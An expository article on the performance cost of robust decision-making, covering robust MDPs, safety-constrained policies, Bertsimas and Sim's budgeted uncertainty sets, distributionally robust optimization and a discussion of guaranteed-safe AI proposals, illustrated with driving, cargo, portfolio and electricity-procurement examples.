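# The performance cost of AI policies that must be safe under every plausible world model

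## What the price of robustness is and how it is measured

The price of robustness is the performance that a decision-maker gives up by guarding against errors in a model of the world, measured when the model turns out to be right. For example, a shop that holds extra stock in case its sales forecast is wrong pays for the storage even when the forecast is accurate. The term comes from Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The same loss occurs in hospital planning, robot control and proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe.

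A world model is a description, usually probabilistic, of how the environment responds to actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. J(π; P) is the performance that a policy π would achieve on average if the model P were true. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines this for sequential decisions. At each step, the decision-maker observes a state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state. Such a model is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. J is the expected sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

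The transition probabilities usually come from a finite record of past events. The observed frequencies give the nominal model P₀, the single best estimate, and π₀ is the best policy for that model. Returns depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and Grand-Clément points out that it is unclear whether a policy that does well under the estimate will also do well under a nearby model. He therefore gathers all the models that are plausible given the data into an uncertainty set. His simplest set contains every model whose probabilities each lie within a radius ε of the observed frequencies. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures distance by a divergence between probability distributions, applied to each state and action separately, and calls the radius a "robustness budget". An uncertainty set of probability distributions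 with no weights assigned to them is a credal set.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst result over the set is best. Grand-Clément describes it as a game in which the decision-maker commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent, often called Nature, picks the model from the set that hurts that policy most. An MDP with an uncertainty set for its transition probabilities is a robust MDP. Write π_r for the robust policy at radius r. The price of robustness is

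J(π₀; P₀) − J(π_r; P₀).

Both terms use the nominal model. Since π₀ is by definition the best policy under that model, the price cannot be negative, and it is zero when the radius is zero.

### Two routes

A driver can make a delivery by a fast route or a slow one. The fast route gives a reward of 10, but an accident there subtracts 100, and the best estimate of the chance of an accident is 1%. The slow route gives a reward of 6 and carries no risk. Under the nominal model the fast route is worth 10 − 100 × 0.01 = 9, so π₀ takes it.

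Suppose the true chance could lie anywhere within r percentage points of the estimate. In the worst model in this set, the chance is 1 + r percent and the fast route is worth 9 − r. The slow route is worth 6 in every model. A driver who follows maximin therefore takes the fast route until r reaches 3, where the two routes tie, and the slow one beyond that. The price jumps from 0 to 3 at that point and stays there however large the set becomes. A small increase in r, from 2.9 to 3.1, is enough to reduce the driver's nominal earnings by a third.

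Jumps like this are normal when the options are few and distinct. *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (Chassein and Goerigk, 2016) defines the uncertainty set as a nominal list of costs plus λ times a fixed shape. An option's worst-case cost is then its nominal cost plus λ times its exposure to the uncertainty. Enlarging the set increases only the radius λ, so one option stays best over a range of radii until another with a higher nominal cost but less exposure overtakes it. The driver's fast route starts with a nominal advantage of 3 and loses 1 for each percentage point of radius, so the best choice changes at a radius of 3 percentage points.

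The price of robustness depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. Suppose a planner wants the fastest route through a road network. If every road's travel time could be higher by the same fraction λ, the worst case multiplies every route's time by 1 + λ. The ranking of routes stays the same, so the price is zero however large λ is. If every road's travel time could instead be higher by the same absolute amount λ, the worst case adds λ for each road on the route, and the robust choice shifts towards routes with fewer roads.

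The price of robustness also depends on the models in the set having no probabilities attached. A driver who instead assigned probabilities to many accident rates, with a mean of 1%, would value the fast route at 9 however wide the spread, because the reward is linear in the accident rate. This driver would lose no expected reward as the spread widened, but would have no worst-case guarantee.

### The guarantee, the regret and the price

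Two other numbers are easily mistaken for the price. One is the fall in the guaranteed value, which is the difference between what π₀ earns under the nominal model and what the robust policy earns in its worst case. For the driver, this difference grows steadily from 0 to 3 as the radius goes from 0 to 3, while the price stays at zero. At a radius of 2, the driver is guaranteed only 7, but takes the same road as before and will still earn 9 if the estimate is right.

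In some problems, guarding against a wider range of models weakens the performance guarantee without raising the price of robustness. One example is linear quadratic control, a standard engineering problem in which a controller steers a linear system against random disturbances at the least quadratic cost. In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) note that if the controller observes the state perfectly and the noise has zero mean, the best policy does not depend on the noise distribution. More noise raises the worst-case cost, but the robust and nominal policies are identical. With imperfect measurements the two policies differ, but the paper's robust controller still cut worst-case costs significantly, with "virtually no performance loss" when the nominal distribution was correct.

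Measuring the price of robustness takes some care when part of the decision can wait until the uncertain quantities are known. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) study plants where engineers must size the equipment before they know these quantities but can change settings such as a reactor's temperature afterwards. To find the price, the researchers keep the robust equipment fixed, re-optimize the settings for the nominal scenario, and compare the result with a plant built for that scenario alone. Using the robust plant's worst-case figures would overstate the price, since the plant can generally do better in ordinary conditions. They report a separate price for each objective, because a plant that loses little money may lose a good deal of product quality.

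The other number is regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned in the world that turned out to be true. The price is the robust policy's regret in the nominal world, and its regret in other worlds can be lower or higher. If the true chance of an accident is 6%, the fast route is worth 4. The cautious driver earns 6 and has no regret, while the driver who trusted the estimate falls short by 2. If accidents never happen, the cautious driver's regret is 4, which is more than the price. A price of 3 is therefore the cautious driver's loss if the estimate is exactly right, and the uncertainty set is there because the estimate may be wrong.

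Another rule, which Chassein and Goerigk set out alongside maximin, is to pick the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest. For the driver, the slow route's largest regret is 4 once the set includes an accident rate of zero, and the fast route's is r − 3. Under this rule, a driver who must commit to one road takes the slow route only when the radius r exceeds 7 points.

The price also depends on which policies are allowed, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the process returns to the start. Two models are plausible, and they differ in which action leads to the good state. Without memory, the best policy against both models is to toss a coin on every visit, which yields half the maximum return. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe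 the result and choose correctly from then on. At γ = 0.9, his formulas give guaranteed returns of about 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it, against 4.74 for a policy chosen with knowledge of the true model. Whichever model is taken as nominal, the price is 2.37 without memory and 0.45 with it, so most of the larger price comes from forbidding the policy to learn.

### Safety limits that must hold in every model

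Maximin protects the reward, but often a decision-maker needs to protect something else, such as an accident rate, and is content to judge rewards by the best estimate. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) define two problems in which a controller must keep its worst-case safety cost under a limit. In the first, the controller maximizes its worst-case return, and in the second, it maximizes its ordinary expected return. They recommend the second when changes in the environment harm safety much more than returns.

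Under a rule of the second kind, the driver's risk of an accident must be at or below 2% in every model of the set. The fast route breaks this rule as soon as the radius exceeds 1 point, at which point the price of robustness jumps to 3. Between 1 and 3 points, the two ways of being careful lead to different routes. At a radius of 2, for example, the fast route still has the better worst case, 7 against 6, but the rule forbids it.

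| Radius (points) | Worst-case value of fast route | Maximin choice | Guaranteed value under maximin | Price under maximin | Choice under the 2% rule | Price under the 2% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | fast | 9 | 0 | fast | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | fast | 8 | 0 | fast | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | fast | 7 | 0 | slow | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | slow | 6 | 3 | slow | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | slow | 6 | 3 | slow | 3 |

With a safety limit and a nominal reward, the price can never fall as the set grows. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) defines the feasible policies as those whose worst-case cost over the uncertainty set stays within the limit. Add models to the set, and the worst-case cost of each policy either stays where it was or rises. A policy that failed before still fails, and some that passed may now fail. The nominal model, which ranks the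 survivors, has not moved. So the best survivor earns the same as before or less, until perhaps no policy survives and the problem has no solution. (The comparison is fair only if π₀ itself obeys the limit under the nominal model. With a limit of 0.5% the driver would be on the slow road before any uncertainty came in, and the loss would be the cost of the limit.)

Under maximin, adding models can lower the price of robustness. At a radius of 10 points, the fast route's worst case is −1, so maximin picks the slow route, at a price of 3. If we add models in which a flood on the slow route turns its payoff of 6 into a loss of 5, whatever the accident rate, the slow route's worst case becomes −5. Maximin then switches back to the fast route, and the price returns to zero. This can happen when the added models introduce new kinds of trouble, but not with Chassein and Goerigk's sets, which keep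 the same shape as they grow, so that each switch gives up nominal performance for lower exposure.

The jump at a radius of 1 point also depends on the driver having to commit to one road. If the rule caps the overall risk and the driver may choose at random, the driver can take the fast route with probability 2/(1 + r). At a radius of 2, that is two trips in three, and the price is 1 instead of 3. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of freedom in a shield that filters a learning agent's actions. The shield keeps a running budget for the probability of breaking the safety rule and allows any random choice of actions whose worst-case expected use of the budget fits within it. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the shield admits every policy that is safe in all the models and no others, and it describes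 an earlier shield for robust MDPs as sound but overly conservative. A crude filter can inflate the measured price by losing reward that the safety limit would have allowed. In the paper's experiments, the agents' returns recovered as more samples narrowed the set of models.

### Why the question arises for AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of AI systems above some risk threshold to supply quantitative safety guarantees at least as strict as the standards for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone is not enough because testers can miss serious failures and conditions after deployment differ from those in the test. Their framework combines a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier,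 which produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

A proof that a policy is safe depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%. They want world models to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where one can assign probabilities to rival theories and use them to bound the risk of harm, and Knightian uncertainty, where such probabilities are unavailable. Their formal definition therefore lets a world model return a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. They expect to need something similar for human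 behaviour, because a model of people that is both accurate and readable may be out of reach. The world model can instead define a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against each of them.

This is the safety-limit form of the problem. The definition doesn't require the policy to earn much, so a system that does almost nothing useful could pass. One of their examples is a screening system for DNA synthesis, which must reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins and accept those with beneficial uses. If the rejection rule must hold under every plausible theory of how a sequence does harm, each further theory can only add rejections, and the price of robustness is the harmless orders rejected.

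Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have made.
- Level 3 is one or more causal models that human experts have fully audited.
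- Level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics.
- Level 5 drops the world model again and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds.

The last level has the largest uncertainty set. The driver could not meet the 2% rule on any road at this level, since some possible world has ice on the slow route too. Dalrymple and colleagues say that without a world model, only specifications about a system's inputs and outputs can be verified, with no reference to what happens afterwards. They suggest Level 5 for sensors, consider that degree of rigour unattainable for social phenomena, and would let one system mix levels.

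Proponents of AI safety guarantees worry that a high "safety tax" will keep developers from adopting them. They argue that specifications and verification tools, once built, can serve many systems, which spreads the expense. This could plausibly lower the cost of producing each guarantee, but it does much less to lower the price of robustness, which is the performance a cautious policy loses with every decision while the set of plausible world models stays wide.

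## Loading cargo and choosing stocks with uncertain numbers

Suppose a freight planner must fill a hold with a strict weight limit, knowing each item's weight only roughly. Such problems are usually written as linear programs, in which the planner chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ to maximize a total value, subject to constraints of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. For the cargo, each x is 1 if the item is loaded and 0 if it is not, the coefficients a are the weights, and b is the capacity. A world model here is a list of coefficients, and the planner decides once, before learning the true ones.

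A plan based on the estimated weights fills the hold almost to the limit. If errors are as likely to go up as down, the true load will be too heavy about half the time. Similar problems arise outside cargo loading. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs, and showed that small errors in the data can make a solution that treats the data as exact useless in practice.

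An early remedy came from Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. He replaced uncertain coefficients with sets of possible values and required the plan to satisfy the constraints for every combination of values in those sets. If each weight lies within âⱼ of its estimate aⱼ, the worst combination has every loaded item at the top of its range, and the constraint becomes

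Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is a safety margin. The problem is still linear, so it is no harder to solve than before. Bertsimas and Sim repeat the complaint that this method gives up too much nominal performance. With 200 uncertain weights, the margin covers the case where all 200 are at their maximum together. Even if each weight were always at its minimum or maximum, with equal odds and independently of the others, all 200 would be at their maximum in about one in 10⁶⁰ loadings.

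Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already proposed a smaller margin, roughly Ω times the square root of Σ âⱼ²xⱼ², where the planner picks Ω. The chance of breaking the constraint is then at most exp(−Ω²/2). But the square root makes the problem nonlinear, a serious drawback when the decisions are yes-or-no, as they are for cargo.

### A budget for errors

Bertsimas and Sim kept the problem linear by limiting how many coefficients can go wrong. The planner picks a number Γ between 0 and n, the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint, and guards against any Γ of them taking their worst values together. For a given plan, the worst case is when the Γ coefficients that can do the most harm all go wrong, so the margin, or protection term, is the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|.

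If three loaded items could be heavier than estimated by 5, 3 and 2 kg, the margin is 5 kg at Γ = 1 and 8 kg at Γ = 2. At Γ = 3 it is 10 kg, which is Soyster's margin. Γ can also be a fraction. At Γ = 1.5, the margin covers all of the largest error and half of the next, for a total of 6.5 kg.

Written out naively, this rule needs a separate constraint for every possible group of Γ coefficients, and for 34 coefficients out of 200 there are far too many groups to list. Bertsimas and Sim avoid the list by noticing that Nature's choice of errors is itself a small linear program. Every such program has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimize

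Γz + Σ pⱼ, subject to z + pⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ| for every j, with z and every pⱼ at least zero.

Any z and p that satisfy these inequalities give a total at least as large as the true margin, so the planner can replace the margin in the constraint with Γz + Σ pⱼ and let the solver choose z and p along with the plan. A total that is too large only wastes capacity, so optimizing the plan favors a small total. For the three items at Γ = 2, setting z = 3 gives p = 2, 0 and 0, and the total is 8 kg as before. The problem becomes one linear program with some extra variables, and the method also works when the quantities must be whole numbers.

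In an ordinary linear program, barring ties, a small increase in Γ lowers the optimal value at a rate of z times the worth of one more unit of capacity. A planner who has solved the problem once can therefore work out the effect of a little more protection without solving it again.

### Why a small budget is often enough

If no more than Γ coefficients differ from their estimates, the plan is certain to satisfy the constraint. If more differ, the plan may still satisfy it, because some errors will make items lighter. If the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and confined to their ranges, as Bertsimas and Sim assume, the chance of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

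The proof first scales each error to lie between −1 and 1. A violation requires a weighted sum of these errors to reach Γ. No weight exceeds 1, because the coefficients outside the protected group can affect the constraint no more than those inside it. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a violation is at most the expected value of the exponential of θ times this sum, divided by exp(θΓ). Because the errors are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, each at most exp(θ²/2). Setting θ = Γ/n gives the bound.

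For a 1% risk the formula requires Γ to be about 3√n. Tossing coins shows why the square root appears. If each error is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the worst possible sum of n errors is n, but the typical size of the sum is only √n because most of the errors cancel. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, under which Γ is roughly 1 + 2.33√n. Their figures for a risk below 1% are:

| Uncertain coefficients n | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the sharper bound | Sharper Γ as a share of n |
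|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, a planner who wants a risk below 1% has to cover even the case where all five go wrong. If each is as likely to go wrong as a fair coin is to land heads, that case comes up 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time.

### Cargo, stocks and PILOT4

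Bertsimas and Sim tried the method on a cargo problem with 200 items. The estimated weights ran from 20 to 29, the values from 16 to 77, and the capacity was 4,000. Each true weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%. Without protection, the best load was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ = 36.8, the load was worth 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, and the risk of overloading was at most 0.57%. With Γ = 59.4, the loss was 2.43% and the risk was below 2 in 100,000. Because the items' values are certain, these losses are exactly the price of robustness.

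Even full protection loses fairly little value here. Raising every weight by 10% has the same effect as cutting the capacity by 9%, to 3,636, and the planner can leave behind the items worth least for their weight.

*Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems* (2026) treats the same kind of cargo problem with a safety margin closer to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's. The margin is the square root of the loaded items' summed variances, multiplied by a constant that depends on the acceptable risk. Items left behind do not affect it. They do affect the alternative that the paper tests it against, where the uncertainty set limits the total error over all items, loaded or not. In the worst case, the unloaded items can be lighter than expected, which leaves room within the limit for the loaded ones to be heavier, so the planner gives up capacity to protect against errors in the weights of items that were never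 loaded.

The second experiment used a portfolio of 150 stocks, an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. Stocks with higher expected returns were also riskier. Stock 150 had an expected return of 20%, give or take 29 points, and stock 1 had 15%, give or take 2.4. The investor maximizes the portfolio's guaranteed return when Γ stocks fall to the bottom of their ranges.

With Γ = 0, the investor puts all the money in stock 150. As Γ rises to 17, the investor spreads the money more widely and the expected return falls to 16.8%. It stays there until Γ is about 41, when the investor suddenly puts all the money in stock 1 and the expected return drops to 15.0%.

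The collapse results from how errors count against the budget. In the flat stretch, the investor holds less of the riskier stocks, so that each stock could lower the portfolio's return by the same amount, about 0.1 percentage points. Each extra unit of Γ therefore lowers the guaranteed return by another 0.1 points. Holding only stock 1 guarantees 12.7% for any Γ of 1 or more, because only one return is uncertain. The diversified portfolio's guarantee falls to the same level when Γ is about 40.

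In 10,000 simulated outcomes, the worst return was 12.5% for the diversified portfolio and 12.7% for stock 1. Switching to stock 1 is a poor trade because it improves the worst outcome by 0.2 points but lowers the average return by 1.8 points and raises the standard deviation of the return from 1.3 points to 2.4. At Γ = 40 the diversified portfolio fell short of its guarantee in only 0.07% of the simulations, so there was almost no risk left for the switch to remove.

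The budget helped much less with PILOT4, a NETLIB problem with 411 rows and 1,000 columns. Some of its coefficients, such as 717.562256, seem unlikely to be known so precisely, and Bertsimas and Sim let each of these vary by 2%. Full protection worsened the objective value by 7.11%. Accepting a 2.3% chance of constraint violation reduced that loss only to 6.90%, and accepting a 16% chance reduced it only to 6.51%. They attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 in any constraint and only one in some. With 29 coefficients, limiting the risk to 1% requires a Γ of about 13.5, nearly half of them. The protection term also covers the largest deviations first, so half of the coefficients can account for most of the full margin.

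Ben-Tal and Nemirovski were surprised to find that robust solutions lost almost nothing on their 90 NETLIB problems, so a loss of 7% is not typical of the library.

### Errors with a common cause

The saving in the cargo problem depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one faulty scale weighed all 200 items, so that every weight is off by the same percentage, anywhere from −10% to +10%. The plan with Γ = 36.8 has a margin of roughly 100 units, which covers a common error of up to about 2.6%. If all errors in the range are equally likely, the hold is overloaded more than a third of the time, although the calculated risk was 0.57%. A planner who wants protection against a faulty scale has to accept close to the full 5.5% loss.

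Bertsimas and Sim give a version of their method for such cases. They write each coefficient as

ãⱼ = aⱼ + Σₖ ηₖgₖⱼ,

where the ηₖ are a few independent sources of error and gₖⱼ is the effect of source k on coefficient j. The budget Γ now limits the number of sources that go wrong, and the probability bound depends on the number of sources instead of the number of coefficients. With five sources the planner is back in the first row of the table and must guard against all of them, however many thousands of coefficients they affect. The saving from the square root largely disappears.

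Knowing the common causes can also make protection cheaper. The damage from source k is the absolute value of Σⱼ gₖⱼxⱼ, in which effects of opposite sign cancel. If a rise in the oil price helps one stock and hurts another, an investor can hold both and remove most of the exposure. Soyster's margin adds up the two stocks' errors as if both could go wrong together, so it gives no credit for the hedge. Cargo offers no such opportunity, because no item gets lighter when the scale reads too low. (Transition probabilities in sequential decisions can share causes in the same way.)

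Planners who know how strongly the errors vary together, but can't identify their sources, can build an uncertainty set from the covariances. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) does this with limits √(1/p − 1) standard deviations wide, where p is the allowed probability of violating a constraint. If p is 1%, the limits are about ten standard deviations wide, whereas a sum of many independent errors needs a margin of only about 2.3. The paper's guarantee, like the bound exp(−Γ²/2n), covers a single constraint. To keep the chance of breaking any of m constraints below p, the paper replaces 1/p with m/p, which widens the limits further.

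Errors may also be linked across constraints. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) starts with a set of possible errors that treats each constraint separately, then intersects it with a second set that links them. This makes the robust plans less conservative. If a plan cannot be adjusted later, the link helps only if it rules out the worst case for at least one constraint, because the plan must satisfy each constraint whatever happens in the others.

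Guarding against every recorded scenario would account for any uncertain numbers that moved together in the past. But using a list of scenarios as the uncertainty set makes all but trivial problems with yes-or-no decisions NP-hard, while an easy problem stays easy with a budgeted set. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, note that after more than 20 years of work on budgeted sets, it was still largely unknown how to construct one from data in a principled way. Their method fits a budgeted set to the recorded scenarios and calculates how much worse the resulting plan can be than one optimized for those scenarios directly. In a small illustration, the plan's worst-case cost over the records is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable. This bound doesn't require an assumption about independence, but it covers only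 scenarios like those on record.

### A budget for electricity prices

In California, public bodies called community choice aggregators buy electricity for local residents. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar, 2026) uses a budget Γ to plan one aggregator's investments up to 2040. The uncertain numbers are hourly market prices, which could be higher than forecast for imports and lower for exports. The paper expresses Γ as a percentage of all the uncertain prices.

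In their nominal plan, sales of surplus power paid for part of the solar capacity. As Γ grew, the robust plans included less solar and much lower exports, while imports hardly changed. Jaradat and colleagues use "price of robustness" for the rise in the worst-case objective, which reached about 14% at Γ = 28% and levelled off near 15%. Here the term means the extra cost at the forecast prices, which was lower. The nominal plan cost $5.2 billion, the plan for Γ = 8% cost $5.5 billion (about 6% more), and the plan for Γ = 40% cost $5.8 billion (about 12% more).

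They then tested the three plans on 157 price paths, most of them random mixtures of six forecasts with persistent deviations added:

| Γ | Cost at forecast prices | Average cost in the test | Average cost in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 8% | $5.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 40% | $5.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

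The robust plans cost more than the nominal plan, both on average and in the worst 5% of futures. (Three runs of the nominal plan did not finish, which could affect its last figure slightly.) The robust plans' costs were more predictable, though. The nominal plan's bad outcomes exceeded its forecast cost by 1.3%, compared with 0.6% for the plan at Γ = 8%. Jaradat and colleagues count this as removing about half of the downside exposure and favour a moderate budget. Predictability helps a buyer that has to keep to its planned costs, but a buyer that only wanted to avoid high bills would have done better in these tests with no protection.

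One price path, with low prices throughout, consistently produced the highest total costs because it reduced export revenue. A budget that counts hours one at a time only crudely represents prices that are low in many hours at once.

### How the best plan changes as the set grows

Raising Γ lets more errors occur together but doesn't change how large each one can be. In Chassein and Goerigk's fixed-shape sets, every error grows in proportion to the radius λ, so each plan's worst-case cost rises linearly with λ.

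Chassein and Goerigk find every plan that is best at some radius by starting with two plans, the one with the lowest nominal cost and the one with the lowest exposure. They calculate the radius at which the two plans have equal worst-case costs and solve the robust problem there. If a third plan beats both, they add it to the list and repeat the search between it and each of the original two. If none does, there are no more plans to find between those two.

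They applied this to a drive across Berlin from north to south, on a network of 12,100 junctions and 19,570 road segments. Random factors changed the travel times, and roads in the centre tended to be the most uncertain. Eleven routes were each best for some range of λ. The nominal route goes straight through the centre, the most robust one makes a long detour around it, and the other nine are compromises between them. A chart of nominal travel time against λ shows the driver how much time each increase in caution adds. With so many routes, the time rises in several steps instead of the single jump that a choice between two roads would give.

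Two straight lines cross only once, so under maximin a plan that stops being the best choice as λ grows never becomes the best again. A plan can return to first place if the planner raises Γ instead. Suppose plan A has a nominal value of 20 and one uncertain number that could lower it by 10, while plan B has a nominal value of 18 and three uncertain numbers that could each lower it by 4. At Γ = 0 the planner chooses A. At Γ = 1, A guarantees 10 and B guarantees 14, so the planner switches to B and gives up 2 in nominal value. At Γ = 3, B guarantees only 6, but A still guarantees 10 because it has no more uncertain numbers. The planner therefore returns to A and gives up no nominal value. Stock 1 won in the end for the same reason.

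Minimizing the largest regret can produce the same kind of reversal even when the set keeps its shape. In a six-junction network that Chassein and Goerigk constructed, one route has a largest regret of 0 at λ = 0, 16.5 at λ = 0.5 and 34 at λ = 1. A second route has largest regrets of 4, 15 and 36 at the same values. The first route is the best choice at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.5, because regret depends on the best alternative in each scenario, and that alternative changes as λ grows.

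A driver with a list of eleven routes must still choose a radius. For planners who have no good basis for choosing one, *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) looks for a single plan that does reasonably well across the whole range of λ.

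## Small and large doses of robustness in data-driven decisions

An investor dividing money among funds or a shop deciding how much stock to order can change the decision by any small amount, unlike a driver who must choose between two roads. The price of robustness can then start near zero and grow smoothly instead of jumping. Investors and shops usually don't know the probabilities they face, but they have a record of past returns or sales. The simplest nominal model P̂ gives every recorded outcome the same probability.

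Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, optimizes against the worst probability distribution near P̂. Some versions of it draw a boundary at a fixed radius. Others let Nature pick any distribution Q, but charge for its distance from the data. The decision-maker then picks x to maximize the lowest value, over all Q, of

E_Q[f(x, Y)] + D(Q, P̂)/δ.

Here f(x, Y) is the reward from decision x when the outcome is Y, and D is a divergence, which is zero if Q equals P̂ and grows as the two differ more. The dose of robustness is δ. When δ is close to zero, the penalty on divergence is so large that the worst-case Q stays essentially at P̂. As δ grows, the penalty weakens and the worst-case Q moves further from P̂. If the rewards are concave in x, penalizing divergence leads to the same decisions as limiting it, because each δ corresponds to a limit equal to the divergence of the worst-case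 Q from P̂.

### Why a small dose is cheap

For small δ, as Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) show in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, this problem is nearly the same as maximizing

mean − (δ/2) × variance

of the reward under the nominal model. To see why, suppose Nature changes the probability of each outcome from p to p(1 + h), where h is small and averages zero. The usual smooth divergences, scaled to a common unit, all come to about half the average of h². Nature's best choice is to set h to −δ times the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the mean, which makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely. The expected reward falls by δ times the variance, and the charge gives half of that back.

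Now write M(x) for the mean and V(x) for the variance. The nominal optimum x₀ is the top of a smooth hill, where the slope of M is zero. The robust decision is the point where M′(x) = (δ/2)V′(x), which puts it at a distance from x₀ of about

δ|V′(x₀)| / (2|M″(x₀)|).

The variance usually has a slope at x₀, so it falls in proportion to the size of this step, and therefore to δ. The mean is flat at x₀, so it falls only in proportion to the square of the step, and therefore to δ². For small doses, the decision-maker gives up about δ/4 of mean reward for each unit of variance removed. This amount rises with the dose, and removing the last unit of variance always lowers the mean by δ/2. *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018) likewise finds that a little robustness always lowers the expected reward on the data at hand, but lowers the variance by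 an order of magnitude more.

For example, suppose an investment of size x earns xY − x²/2, where Y is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The mean reward is x − x²/2 and the variance is x², so the nominal optimum is x = 1, with a mean reward of 0.5. Let D be relative entropy, the average of log(q/p) under Nature's distribution. The lowest value Nature can reach is then exactly −(1/δ) log E[exp(−δf)]. Because the reward is normal, this equals the mean minus δ/2 times the variance, with no approximation:

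x − x²/2 − δx²/2.

This is largest at x = 1/(1 + δ).

| δ | Decision x | Fall in mean reward | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 11% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 56% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 83% | 99% |

Removing the first 17% of the variance lowers the mean by less than 1%. Raising δ from 1 to 3 cuts the variance by another 19 percentage points and the mean by another 31.

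In the same example with a fixed radius, the worst-case model lowers the mean of Y by some amount s, which uses up a relative entropy of s²/2. The investor's best reply is x = 1 − s, and the price of robustness is also s²/2. Guarding against an error of 0.1 in the mean therefore reduces the nominal reward by 0.005, or 1%. Guarding against an error of 0.5 reduces it by 25%, and an investor who guards against an error of 1 invests nothing.

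### Rewards on new data

So far we have assumed that the nominal model is correct. In practice it is estimated from data, and the decision that looks best on the data partly fits their noise. Suppose the investor sees n draws of Y and uses their average as the mean. The robust decision is this average divided by 1 + δ, and its expected reward on new draws is highest at δ = 1/n instead of zero. With ten draws, a dose of 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.450 to 0.455 and cuts the variance by 17%. The price of robustness is still positive because it is measured under the nominal model, even though the expected reward on new draws is higher.

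Gotoh and colleagues show that small doses of robustness work similarly for concave rewards in general. On new data, a little robustness significantly reduces the variance of the reward, while its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller.

A value of δ that is a small dose in one problem may be a large dose in another, because δ depends on the units of the reward. An investor who switches from dollars to cents must divide δ by 100 to reach the same decision.

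### Where the cheap range ends

The argument holds only if the reward is smooth and concave and the mean is flat at the optimum. Bertsimas and Sim's investor starts at a corner solution, with everything in the stock with the highest expected return, where the mean is not flat. Moving money to another stock lowers the expected return at a constant rate, so a small move loses as much per dollar as a large one.

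The dose must also be small, meaning that δ times the typical spread of rewards is well below 1. At larger doses, the variance can badly understate the danger of a rare disaster. The driver's fast route gives a reward of 10, or −90 after an accident, so its mean is 9 and its variance is 99. At δ = 0.05, the mean-variance formula gives this route a value of about 6.5, still better than the slow route's 6. The exact value under relative entropy is −8.1, because Nature's best response is to raise the chance of an accident from 1% to 60%. The driver switches to the slow route once δ passes about 0.024 under the exact rule, but only at 0.061 under the approximation. So the small-dose result that robustness sacrifices little performance is least reliable for rare, severe losses, which are often the reason for wanting robustness.

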